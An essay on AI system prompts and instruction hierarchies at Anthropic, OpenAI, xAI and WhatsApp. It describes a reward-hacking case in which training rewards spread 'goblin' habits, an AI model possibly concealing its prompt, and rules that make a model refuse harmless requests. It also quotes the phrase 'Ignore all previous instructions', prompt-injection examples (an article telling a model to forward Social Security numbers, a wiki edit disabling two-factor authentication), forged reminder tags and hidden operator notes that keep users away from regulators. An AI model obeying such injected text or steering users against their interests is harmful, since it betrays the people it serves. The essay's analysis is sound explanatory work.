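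Chat prompts are beginning to resemble agent prompts. The April ChatGPT copy gives the model a container, an isolated computer where it can run commands, and includes instructions for long jobs. The model should report its progress in one or two short sentences about every 15 seconds or after two or three tool calls, because the user is watching and might want to interrupt.

Anthropic has been removing instructions from the system prompts of its newest agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Tariq Shihipar, who works on the product's technical side, as saying that the Fable 5 class of models "want a smaller system prompt". He thinks examples tend to hold these models back because the models come up with better ideas than the examples contain. Anthropic now tries to guide them with context instead of prohibitions. The file that Pliny extracted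 from Claude Code in November was still enormous, so Shihipar's figure probably covers only the general instructions.

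## Rules of conduct and what prompted them

Companies also use the prompt to set rules of conduct that apply in every chat. Anthropic's published prompts are the best source because they consist mostly of such rules.

### When Claude refuses

In the Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to help with a request by default unless doing so would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". A request that is only edgy or uncomfortable doesn't meet that standard.

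The exceptions come next, and the longest deal with weapons and child safety. On weapons, Claude disregards the user's stated purpose and judges the conversation as a whole, so a user can't assemble a forbidden design from steps that each look harmless. On child safety, Claude must not assume an innocent explanation the user hasn't given, and after one refusal it stays very cautious for the rest of the chat.

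Some exceptions are stricter than the default. Claude must not write or explain malicious code even for teaching, so it could refuse to tell a student how a famous 1990s virus worked, although the answer would hardly put anybody at risk. Anthropic doesn't specify in the prompt which of the two rules takes priority.

In September, Anthropic added a paragraph on illegal drugs to the Fable 5.1 prompt. Claude should explain dangerous interactions and the signs of an overdose but must not recommend doses or combinations. It can instead refer users to three harm-reduction sites. Willison ran a script over every other Claude prompt on record and found that these were the first links to sites outside Anthropic's own. The Opus 5 prompt still had no such paragraph in November.

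### Users in distress

If a user is in crisis, Claude Opus 5 must put the person's wellbeing ahead of the task, since a fluent answer that stays on topic can still do harm. Claude would normally answer a factual question about a medicine, but if the user has just described a painful experience and could use the information for self-harm, it withholds the information and responds to the distress. If a researcher asks about suicide, Claude answers and follows with an offer to help find support if the subject is personal.

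In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic is more exact about diagnosis. Claude may not call a user's state depression unless the user has used the word first, because Anthropic considers this a diagnosis even in casual conversation. Claude can describe what the person is going through and suggest a doctor or therapist. If a user has had a bad experience with a crisis service, Claude is told to acknowledge it without agreeing that all future help will go the same way.

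By 30 October, Anthropic had also told Opus 5 not to ask safety-assessment questions when it suspects a mental health crisis. The model should instead state its concern and offer resources. Anthropic gives no reason for this rule, which is surprising, since a person answering a crisis line would normally ask such questions. The reason may be that a chatbot can't do much with the answers.

### Politics, law and medicine

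If a user asks for an essay in favor of rent control, Claude writes the best case that supporters would make, presents it as theirs and ends with the opposing view. It does the same for an essay against rent control, and it refuses only when a position is very extreme. Claude can decline to share its opinion on a current dispute, but it doesn't have to claim that it has none.

Opus 5 has separate rules for describing politicians and for judging them. If a user asks who a senator is, Claude describes the senator's background and record, favorable or not, and leaves out what critics and supporters think. If the user asks whether the senator is right about tariffs, Claude gives the arguments that real critics or supporters make, then a few sentences for the other side.

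Anthropic added a paragraph about voting on 9 November, six days after the US midterm elections. The paragraph lets Claude organize each race around a user's priorities and name a candidate who fits them, but Claude must not name a party, fill out the ballot or list votes race by race. It isn't clear what Claude should do if the user asks about one race after another. The date suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic was reacting to conversations from the campaign. Anthropic had already introduced a test of longer conversations about elections when it released Opus 5 in July.

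When users ask legal or financial questions, Claude is supposed to give them the facts they need to make their own decision, avoid confident recommendations and mention that it isn't a lawyer or financial advisor. If a user asks whether to sell some shares, Claude can explain the tax and the risks, but it shouldn't simply answer yes.

The rule on non-prescription medicine for children, which Anthropic added to the Opus 5 prompt by 30 October, is much more detailed. If the parent gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude asks for both. It then searches for the product's label, checks it against an official copy and reports the label's dose. If web search is off, Claude must not give a number from memory and instead sends the parent to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. According to the prompt, this is because a small error can seriously harm an infant.

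This rule applies only when the user explicitly says that the medicine is for a child. A parent who asks for the dose "for 12 kilos" has not said so, although the weight almost certainly means a child. A model that followed the wording literally would not apply the rule here, where it clearly matters.

### Tone, formatting and self-respect

Anthropic also regulates small habits. Claude may curse only if the user asks for it or curses a lot, and even then sparingly. Opus 5 may ask at most one question per reply. After using its tools, Fable 5.1 must state the answer in one or two sentences and can't just reply "Done."

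Between July and the end of October, Anthropic added instructions on writing style to the Opus 5 prompt. Claude is to write "the way a knowledgeable person would talk" and to avoid asides between dashes, sentences built on the pattern "not X, but Y", and stock phrases such as "worth noting". The prompt itself contains many asides between dashes.

The rule about Claude's dignity has changed more than once. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.5 prompt that Claude could "insist on kindness and dignity" from a rude user, a sentence it had added to the prompts for two other models five days earlier (Willison, 2025). By September 2026, the Fable 5.1 prompt no longer mentioned insisting on kindness or dignity. Under that prompt, Claude still "deserves respectful engagement" and needn't apologize to someone who is unnecessarily rude, but it should aim to admit real mistakes, keep working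 on the problem and maintain its self-respect.

The later version is more useful to users. An angry user may be wrong, and a model that becomes more submissive with every insult might give up a correct answer.

### Rules in other products

ChatGPT's study mode has nearly the opposite default to Claude's. In the prompt that Willison extracted in July 2025, OpenAI tells the model to guide students with hints and questions so that they find the answer themselves. It should first ask about their goals and school level, and if they don't reply, aim its explanations at a tenth-grade student. The most important rule, written in capitals, is "DO NOT DO THE USER'S WORK FOR THEM." Students choose this kind of refusal when they turn the mode on, and it has nothing to do with danger.

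xAI's rules for Grok in early July 2025 resemble Claude's on politics in one respect. For current events and subjective claims, Grok had to look for sources representing all parties. But xAI also told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and added, "No need to repeat this to the user." A reader of Claude's essay on rent control can see the opposing view at the end and judge it. A Grok user couldn't see that the model had discounted some sources from the start. Another line told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Willison suspected that these lines had caused Grok's antisemitic replies that month, though xAI blamed other instructions.

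The rules of conduct in Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool, are about code. The June 2025 prompt tells the model to comment code sparingly, to use comments to explain why the code does something, and never to address the user in them. A programmer may keep the file for years and doesn't want remarks from a conversation left in it.

These examples show how much the rules depend on the product, but they are a poor basis for ranking the companies. OpenAI, for example, may train a model in how to respond to a user in crisis, in which case the prompt needn't mention it.

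### Four ways to write a rule

A company can write a rule as a ban, describe the character it wants, give a reason or show an example.

| Form | Example | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | Don't answer homework questions | ChatGPT study mode, July 2025 |
| Description of character | "Claude is intellectually curious" | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |
| Rule with a reason | No formatting in emotional chats, because it makes the tone formal | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
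| Worked example with rationale | An axolotl on a birthday banner in place of Sonic | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 |

A flat ban works well when the company can name exactly what it wants to prevent, and anyone can check whether the model obeyed. But it works badly in unusual cases, such as when a student in study mode has used every hint and still can't do the first step. The model must then withhold the answer, although a worked solution might teach more than another hint.

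Exact numbers have a similar weakness. Breunig suggests that Anthropic removed the recommended numbers of searches from the Fable 5.1 prompt because Claude had followed them too literally. He compares this to a child who is told to clean his room and piles everything from the floor on the desk.

A description of character covers situations that nobody foresaw. A curious person would ask a beekeeper and a widower different questions, and no list of rules could cover every case. But very different replies can fit the same description. In the Opus 5 prompt, an instruction to keep answers brief follows the paragraph about curiosity. The model has to balance the two itself, and a tester would struggle to show that it had balanced them badly.

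A reason can help the model apply a rule to new cases. Anthropic included one when it revised its rule on bullet points. In Fable 5's prompt, it told Claude to write reports and explanations without bullets unless the user asked for a list. In Fable 5.1's, it allowed bullets where they help with clarity and ruled out formatting in friendly or emotional chats, because any formatting can make the tone too formal. The model can infer from this that a bold heading would also be wrong in a message to someone whose dog has died.

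Breunig says Fable 5 and Opus 5 write in bulleted lists "while actively avoiding bullets", by which he means they pack short points into dense paragraphs. He partly blames the older rule, which discouraged bullets without giving a reason. This may be right for Fable 5, but it doesn't fit Opus 5, whose first published prompt, from July, already had the milder rule that allows bullets where they help. Unless an unpublished version of the prompt was stricter, Opus 5 must have acquired the habit in training.

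Giving reasons also has a drawback, because users can argue that a reason doesn't apply to them. This hardly matters for rules about bullet points, but it matters a great deal for child safety. In its child-safety rules, Anthropic tells Fable 5.1 to state only the general principle when it refuses. The model must not reveal which detail led to the refusal, since this would teach people how to reword the request. Anthropic also tells the model that if it notices itself reinterpreting a request to make it acceptable, it should take this as a signal to refuse.

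A worked example is useful for showing how several rules fit together in one reply. Anthropic follows the birthday-banner example with a rationale that lists each step, such as declining in a single sentence and not explaining how Claude recognized Sonic. This helps the model distinguish the important features of the reply from the incidental ones.

The axolotl is an incidental detail in the example, but Claude repeated it in Willison's test. He wondered whether Fable 5.1 would now be slightly more likely to think about axolotls in general. A second example in the same section, about the cover of *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, may reduce the problem because its reply is quite different. In it, Claude offers either an original picture-book cover or a discussion of the real one's composition and colors.

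### The goblins in Codex

Companies rarely explain why they added a particular rule. Anthropic has said only that it periodically updates Claude's prompt to improve responses. The cause of one strange rule, however, is well documented.

In April 2026, OpenAI published the instructions that its coding tool Codex gives to GPT-5.5. They forbid the model to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question. According to Ars Technica, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, the ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, near an ordinary reminder about emojis. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* places it close to an instruction that the model match its tone to its personality.

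OpenAI explained the rule on 29 April, a day after Willison posted it on his blog. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI did not find the increases alarming at the time.

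The numbers rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT then offered. That personality, Nerdy, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. By these figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses. The system prompt for Nerdy called for "playful use of language" and described the world as strange, but it didn't mention any creatures.

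The model's references to creatures such as goblins came from its training. OpenAI had trained the model to be nerdy by scoring its answers automatically and rewarding those with high scores. When the company compared answers to the same task, those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

OpenAI gave these rewards only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, mentions of the creatures grew by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI thinks answers containing goblins then ended up in the examples it used for later training and made the next model even more likely to mention them.

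OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. Employees who tried the new model in Codex noticed the goblins at once, and the company added the ban to the instructions. It also published a command that starts Codex without the ban.

The account is OpenAI's own, but it explains details that an invented story probably would not. When the company searched GPT-5.5's training examples, it found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the overused words, and the ban includes all four. It also found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, and frogs are not in the ban.

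### The ban on "honestly"

Anthropic forbids Claude to say "genuinely", "honestly" or "straightforward". It explains that Claude is honest by default and that these words "come off as disingenuous". If an assistant says it honestly likes an essay, the writer may wonder whether its other compliments were honest.

The purpose of the rule is documented, but Anthropic doesn't explain why the rule had to be in the prompt. Willison links it to a common complaint about Claude's style. Breunig calls it a hot fix, a programmer's term for a quick repair to a product already in use. He thinks either the habit was hard to train out of Fable 5.1 or somebody reported it too late.

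The same sentences were already in the Opus 5 prompt on 24 July, more than five weeks before Fable 5.1 came out. That rules out a last-minute addition for a single model, but it doesn't show which of Breunig's explanations is right, because the training of Fable 5.1 may have been nearly complete by then. The ban was still in the Opus 5 prompt in November. A repair of this kind is more plausible because OpenAI has described making one in the goblin case.

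### Lyrics, characters and a lawsuit

The Fable 5.1 prompt of 1 September has a long new section on copyright. Claude may not reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles, even in part. Anthropic also blocks several ways around the rule. For instance, Claude must refuse to write out a melody note by note, or to continue a song that the user pastes in one line at a time and claims to have written. Once Claude has refused, it must also refuse narrower versions of the request for the rest of the chat.

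Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are allowed. Claude relies on what it knows about the work's date, whatever the user claims, and refuses if it isn't sure. The limit is slightly stricter than US law. Copyright in works of that age lasts 95 years, so works from 1929 and 1930 were also in the public domain by 2026.

The section also covers pictures, including those that Claude draws by writing code. Claude may not copy a particular album cover, logo or product design, and it may not draw a known character at all, even in a new pose or style. It judges a request by what the finished picture would look like, so a user can't get Mickey Mouse by asking for a mouse with round black ears, red shorts and yellow shoes.

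These rules put some burden on people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic explicitly lets Claude work with a user's own artwork or logo, but doesn't explicitly allow the same for a user's own song. A songwriter who pastes in their new chorus one line at a time is doing what Anthropic describes as a way around the rule.

Willison pointed out that the section appeared within days of news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training on databases of song lyrics, and he doubted this was a coincidence. Anthropic doesn't mention the lawsuit in the prompt, so the connection is an inference from the timing and the subject.

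The lawsuit may not have prompted the rule. Anthropic was releasing a new model that week and would have published a new prompt anyway. As Willison describes it, the lawsuit concerns what Anthropic trained on, while the rule concerns what Claude writes. Still, a company in such a dispute would prefer its assistant not to recite the songs. The rule also covers cartoon characters and logos, which have little to do with music publishers. Willison suggests that this part was added because Fable may have become good enough at drawing with code for copying to be a problem.

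Another reason for doubt is that the refusal rules in the Opus 5 prompt contained nothing about lyrics in July, October or November. People use Opus 5 in the same app, and the publishers could object to its answers just as easily. Anthropic may cover lyrics in an unpublished block. Both prompts also mention an "ip_reminder", a warning that Anthropic can insert during a chat, presumably about intellectual property. The lawsuit may well have hastened the rule on lyrics, but it probably doesn't explain the whole section.

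### Rules that disappeared

Deletions are even harder to explain than additions. In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic told Claude not to encourage people to rely on it too much. Claude was told never to thank someone merely for reaching out, ask them to keep talking, or repeat that it was willing to continue. Anthropic removed this passage from the Fable 5.1 prompt.

Breunig suggests that the passage may have been removed for a good reason, such as making Claude end conversations too abruptly, or a bad one, such as leading people to use Claude less. He has no data on either. The passage was already missing from the Opus 5 prompt in July, so its removal from Fable 5.1 was probably not an accident. Both prompts still include a rule that if a user is ready to leave, Claude must not ask them to stay or try to get another message.

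A company's interests may therefore have influenced these rules, but the texts alone can't prove that they did. In two other cases, the wording itself favored the company or its owner.

### Grok and the sources critical of Musk and Trump

On 23 February 2025, an X user who calls himself Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of instructions to Grok 3. One line read, "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." In Walls's post, which Latin Times reproduces, the line appears in the part of the prompt that deals with search results. Musk was then working for Trump's administration.

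If a user asked who spread the most misinformation on X, the new line required Grok to disregard any search result that named Musk or Trump and answer from the rest. The user would see an answer with sources and no sign that any were missing.

Grok's rule excluded pages because of what they concluded, whereas a rule against unreliable sources would have told Grok to check who wrote a page and what evidence it gave. Taken literally, Grok's rule also excluded any article that mentioned the accusation in order to rebut it.

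Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the same day that the line was real. According to Fortune (2025), he blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also wrote that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, and that "Elon was not involved at any point". The Decoder (2025) quotes him as calling the line "obviously not in line with our values".

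VentureBeat reported a backlash from critics who questioned whether xAI was putting Musk's personal image ahead of transparency, although he had promised a "maximally truth-seeking" AI.

The screenshots and Babuschkin's confirmation establish that the instruction existed. xAI is the only source for the rest, including the employee's motive and Musk's lack of involvement. Even if its account is true, one person was able to change which evidence Grok used for every user without needing approval from anyone at the company. xAI blamed another unauthorized edit three months later.

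Users found the line because xAI did not try to stop Grok from revealing its prompt. The company had not yet started publishing its prompts.

### WhatsApp's hidden notes about regulators

The second case concerns WhatsApp's help pages. On 8 October 2026, Redact, a company that sells tools for deleting old social media posts, found text in the pages' code that was invisible on the screen. Redact's founder, Dan Saltman, reports in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (2026) that the company then read all 545 pages linked from the help center and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them.

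Most of the blocks were harmless. *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the example of a note explaining that refunds for WhatsApp Plus go through the app store. The blocks' heading included "LLM", short for large language model, which suggested that they were meant for an AI.

One of the two exceptions was on the page about deleting an account. WhatsApp lets people do this only in the app, on their main phone and with a working number. Somebody who has lost the phone has to wait for WhatsApp to delete the account automatically, which takes 30 days after deactivation. If the account is just unused, it generally takes 120 days, or 365 in the United States. The visible text explained this. The hidden text repeated it and added, "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." It also instructed the AI not to suggest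 that WhatsApp could delete the account manually or that the user could try another phone with an active number.

The other was on the page about reporting and blocking, and it applied when a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action. The AI then could not cite WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, discuss the company's liability or engage in any legal debate. It also could not refer to privacy laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, even if the user brought them up, but it could recommend a qualified legal professional.

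WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe is more open. It states that users can complain to a regulator and names the law that gives them this right.

Both notes were still online on the evening of 15 October. By the early hours of 18 October, WhatsApp had removed all 102 blocks and left the visible pages unchanged. Saltman and the magazine WIRED published his findings the next day. Redact has a commercial interest in accounts being hard to delete, but the evidence doesn't depend on its word. The Internet Archive's copy of the deletion page from 9 October contains the hidden text, and WIRED's journalists checked archived copies themselves, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026).

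WhatsApp told WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot, which answers people who contact WhatsApp for help. It said that a bug had made the notes appear in the pages and that it had fixed the bug. Its spokesperson, Joshua Breckman, said the company wants its support chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice".

The notes were therefore not part of the prompt for Meta AI, the general assistant inside WhatsApp. They were also narrower than Ofonagoro's headline about not mentioning privacy complaints suggests. One applied to people who could no longer delete their account themselves, and the other to conversations about legal action. The texts show WhatsApp's instructions to the chatbot, but not how often it followed them.

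WhatsApp's explanation fits the note about legal action fairly well. If a support bot misinterprets the terms of service, a customer may try to hold the company to what the bot wrote. Anthropic is also careful about legal questions, but it lets Claude explain the relevant facts if Claude mentions that it isn't a lawyer. Claude could therefore tell a user what the GDPR is, which WhatsApp's bot could not do.

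The explanation is much weaker for the deletion note. Telling people that a regulator exists is not legal advice, and WhatsApp does so in its own privacy policy. The note also applied to users who had lost their phone and hadn't mentioned the law. They could complain to a European data protection authority for free, and a complaint would create work for WhatsApp. Forbidding the bot to promise a manual deletion that WhatsApp doesn't offer would protect users from false hope, but it is hard to see how they benefit from not hearing about the regulator.

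xAI disowned its instruction and attributed it to one employee. WhatsApp defended the purpose of its notes and described only their appearance on the pages as a mistake. Its reply leaves open whether the support chatbot still receives the same instructions from somewhere the public can't see.

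## Whose instructions count and what must stay secret

A company's rules can conflict with what an operator or user asks for, and a web page or file may also contain instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document that sets out how much weight the model should give each source. They train their models to follow these documents, so only small parts of the ranking appear in the system prompts.

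### OpenAI's chain of command

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by where they come from. A system message comes from OpenAI, a developer message from whoever built the application, and a user message from the person using it. An operator's system prompt therefore counts as a developer message. In ChatGPT, OpenAI may write both the system and developer messages.

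| Level | Where the instructions come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Only the Model Spec | No sexual content involving minors |
| System | The Spec and OpenAI's system messages | Speak only in the preset voice |
| Developer | The Spec and the operator's messages | Give a math student hints, not solutions |
| User | The Spec and the user's messages | Solve this problem step by step |
| Guideline | The Spec's weakest defaults | Avoid swearing |
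| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, the model's own earlier replies | An order hidden in a web page |

The model first collects every instruction that might apply. It then drops any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and any that look like a mistake. Suppose an operator has set up a math tutor that gives only hints, and a student types "Ignore all previous instructions" and demands the solution. The tutor should suggest a first step instead, because the operator's instruction ranks above the student's, even though the student's came later. Without the operator's instruction, the student would get the full solution.

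OpenAI gives operators this much control partly because it expects those who restrict their users too heavily to lose customers, but users can hardly leave over a restriction they can't see.

OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The roles are much the same. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A new subsection explains how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what people want.

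The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged" between the two versions. Root rules still come only from the Spec, but OpenAI moved the rule on limiting side effects, such as deleted files, from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Claude Opus told Mowshowitz that this made no practical difference, given what users could already do, but he was still sorry to see the change.

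### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, names the same parties. Claude generally trusts Anthropic most, then operators, then users, but this isn't a strict ranking. Anthropic compares an operator to a fairly trusted employer, whose instructions Claude should follow if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. For example, if an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, Claude can assume that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting flight delays.

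Operators can limit what Claude does for users, but they can't make it work against those users. Regardless of the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. Claude treats instructions in emails, documents and search results as information, not as orders.

An instruction like WhatsApp's to avoid mentioning the regulator would be hard to judge under either document. OpenAI's ranking places the operator above the user, so a model would have to decide whether a higher rule on honesty applied. Claude would have to decide whether the operator was narrowing Claude's job or using Claude against the customer.

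### Where the order appears in the prompts

The core prompt for Fable 5 doesn't mention operators. In the Claude app, Anthropic is both the model's maker and the operator, so the prompt deals mostly with Anthropic's rules and the user's wishes.

The prompt distinguishes fixed rules from defaults. The rule on cursing is a default because users can relax it. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has also implicitly allowed swearing. The rules on weapons and malicious code are fixed. When Claude refuses to work on malicious code, Anthropic lets it explain that the app doesn't allow this even for legitimate purposes, in line with the constitution's rule about telling users what Claude can't do.

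OpenAI's hidden GPT-5 API prompt also sets verbosity to 3, but the model should treat this "only as a *default*" and defer to developers and users on length. Willison presumes that the hidden text otherwise outranks a developer's own prompt. His test shows that both instructions reached the model, but not which would take priority, because stating the date and speaking French don't conflict.

### Reminders that a user can imitate

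Anthropic can also give Claude instructions in the middle of a chat. The Fable 5 prompt lists six of these reminders and warnings: image_reminder, cyber_warning, system_warning, ethics_reminder, ip_reminder and long_conversation_reminder. Anthropic may send them when a classifier is triggered or another condition is met. A classifier is a program that sorts text, here probably to flag risky messages.

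Anthropic describes only the last. Claude may follow the system prompt less closely as a chat gets longer, so Anthropic adds this reminder to the user's message. Claude should follow it when relevant and otherwise continue normally.

This method has a weakness, because the model sees only text. Software marks where the user's message begins and ends, but users can type anything in between. A user could end a message with a tag called ethics_reminder and write inside it that Anthropic has approved the request. Claude has no other way of reaching Anthropic during a chat to check the claim.

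Anthropic deals with this by promising never to send a reminder that reduces Claude's restrictions or asks Claude to act against its values. If a tag claims to lift a restriction, Claude can therefore conclude that it is fake without knowing who wrote it. A tag that asks for more caution may also be fake, but then the user has usually only made the assistant stricter. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should likewise scrutinize requests to loosen its behavior more than requests to be careful.

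The promise also makes it safer to publish the reminders' names, because someone who forges a reminder using a name from Anthropic's website gains little by it.

The promise doesn't cover every fake tag. One might contain an instruction to recommend a particular brand of vitamins, which neither lifts a restriction nor obviously violates Claude's values. Here Anthropic only tells Claude to approach tags in the user's turn with caution. People do write in places that software normally fills, as with Pliny's hidden sentence about turtles, which was in a tag that Claude's website attaches to messages.

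The user may not know the text is there. In an example from OpenAI's Spec, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The last line of the article is an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" (Social Security number) and forward any matches to an outside address. The line is part of the user's message and has no quotation marks, so its position alone would give it the user's authority. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, point out the strange instruction and not act on it unless the user asks again.

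A user can also deliberately give authority to a document. In another of OpenAI's examples, an employee tells the model to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. Because the employee told the model to obey the page, it can't ignore the page as text without authority. It has to recognize that no sensible IT department would ask for this, then check with the employee before acting.

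### What a model may reveal about its prompt

Companies have given their models different instructions about secrecy. Microsoft told Bing's chatbot to hide its alias, and Meta forbade its WhatsApp assistant from disclosing its instructions. The core prompt for Fable 5 contains no order to keep the prompt secret. The model's successor described unpublished rules to Willison when he asked.

The default in OpenAI's 2025 Spec falls between these two. A model can usually tell users its identity, model family, knowledge cutoff and tools, but it must keep the wording and full details of system and developer messages private. OpenAI compares the model to a customer-service agent who uses a training manual to answer questions but doesn't hand it over or even confirm that it exists.

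Operators can mark parts of a prompt as shareable. In OpenAI's example, a shop tells the model that it can't give refunds, which need staff approval, and that it should use empathetic language when explaining this to customers. The shop lets the model tell customers about the first instruction but not the second.

Secrecy sometimes conflicts with honesty. If a system message bans the word "delve" and a user asks whether the instructions mention it, the Spec says the model should decline to answer, since "yes" would reveal the instruction and "no" would be a lie. OpenAI recognizes that even a refusal can reveal a secret. A user could ask about a hundred words and see which question the model refuses to answer. OpenAI permits a lie as a last resort, to protect information that a higher-level instruction explicitly makes confidential or when a user is clearly trying to trick the model.

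A model can also mislead users by not mentioning an instruction it is following. OpenAI forbids this unless the instruction is explicitly marked as confidential, an exception that an operator with something to hide is likely to use. For example, if an operator allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should say that it can't answer in miles before giving the figure in kilometers.

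Anthropic's constitution is stricter about lying. Claude can decline to share a system prompt or to name the model behind a product, but it can't deny being Claude.

OpenAI's models have varied in how readily they reveal their prompts. In July 2025, ChatGPT gave Willison the study mode prompt after a simple request. A few weeks later, he found GPT-5 "very resistant" to sharing its hidden API prompt.

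### Did Grok 4 Heavy hide its prompt?

xAI had taken a clear position against secrecy. In the post that he later deleted, Babuschkin had written that the company did not protect its system prompts. In July 2025, a user's report seemed to show that xAI had abandoned this principle in its most expensive product.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, relayed a report from an anonymous user of Grok 4 Heavy, a model that spends longer on each answer and was available only on a $300-a-month plan. The user asked Grok to show its system prompt, and after 98.54 seconds it replied that it was unable to. When the user asked whether this was because the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, Grok answered "Yes." Sometimes the model began to print parts of the prompt before something stopped it.

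Willison published the accusation on 12 July, then added two innocent explanations. The first was that the app may have a bug that stops it from properly showing XML tags, which Grok's prompt apparently contains. These are labels in angle brackets, which web pages also use. Another user told Grok 4 Heavy to replace the brackets with underscores, and after about five minutes it printed what looked like the beginning of a prompt.

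The second was that Grok 4 Heavy may have searched the web and found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt. If so, the printed text may not have been its own prompt, and the experiment with underscores is much weaker evidence of a display bug. Willison concluded that it was impossible to tell, because xAI reveals so little about how Grok 4 Heavy produces its answers.

The evidence that xAI hid the prompt is weak. The "Yes" answered a leading question, and a model may agree with whatever explanation a user suggests. A display bug would explain the interrupted printouts, but it explains the refusal less well, because the refusal was an ordinary sentence without any tags. An official copy of the prompt could have settled whether it contained a secrecy instruction. Willison urged xAI to reaffirm its commitment to transparency and to update its public repository automatically whenever a new prompt goes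 live.

### The arguments over disclosure

OpenAI's main published argument for secrecy is that a detailed policy on which dangerous information a model should withhold may itself contain some of that information, which people could misuse. Anthropic's ban on explaining child-safety refusals reflects a similar worry, and the ban covers Claude's reasoning as well as its reply.

But this argument only justifies withholding parts of a prompt. Anthropic publishes its child-safety rules but leaves out the wording of its reminders. OpenAI accepts that some such messages don't have to be confidential and encourages developers to share information about their policies.

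Companies may also fear that competitors will copy their prompts. Copying does happen, as the overlap between Tencent's CodeBuddy and the open-source tool Cline suggests. But secrecy gives well-known chatbots little protection, because collectors often post their prompts within days of a release. Competitors can use an unconfirmed copy if it produces good results, while users need the official text to know what the company really wrote. A small operator whose product is mostly a prompt has a stronger reason to keep it secret, since fewer people try to extract it.

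Another argument, that prompts change too often to be a useful public record, is a weak reason to withhold them, because software can publish each version with its date, and frequent changes make the dates more useful. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) doesn't discuss publishing prompts, but it makes a related point that is a good reason to have a Spec without technical details, which may change even when the desired behavior stays the same. It calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that the Spec describes what OpenAI wants and not every step towards it.

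OpenAI's reasons for publishing the Spec also support publishing prompts. OpenAI argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, and that publishing the intended behavior helps them distinguish a bug from a feature. For example, without the text of Grok 3's instruction about Musk and Trump, users could not have known whether Grok was overlooking sources critical of the two men by accident or because somebody at xAI had told it to.

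In the same document, OpenAI says it has committed never to use system messages in products such as ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. Outsiders can test ChatGPT's answers for bias, but they can't verify what the system messages contain unless OpenAI publishes them or an accurate version leaks.

Supporters of disclosure have different needs. Babuschkin argued that users should be able to see what a company asks of its model. The AI Futures Project called for disclosure in its essay *Make The Prompt Public*. Willison, a developer, wants to know everything that goes into the model he pays for. He wrote that he would be "much more comfortable" with GPT-5's hidden prompt if he knew exactly what was in it.

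Researchers want to track how system prompts change over time. Breunig traced nine kinds of instruction, such as avoiding emojis or the word "honestly", across the prompts for four Claude Opus models. He observes that companies often remove an instruction once training has fixed the problem, and that the problem sometimes returns. Researchers can do this work from leaked prompts without a company's help, but official records are a safer source.

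A published prompt explains only part of a model's behavior. When Anthropic first released Claude's prompts, VentureBeat called this a step towards opening the "black box", but noted that the source code, training data and weights remained private. A company could also hide a bias from readers of the prompt by training it into the model.

### What the law asks

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for language models that federal agencies buy. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

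The order directed the White House budget office to let vendors comply with the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. It also directed the office to avoid requiring model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.
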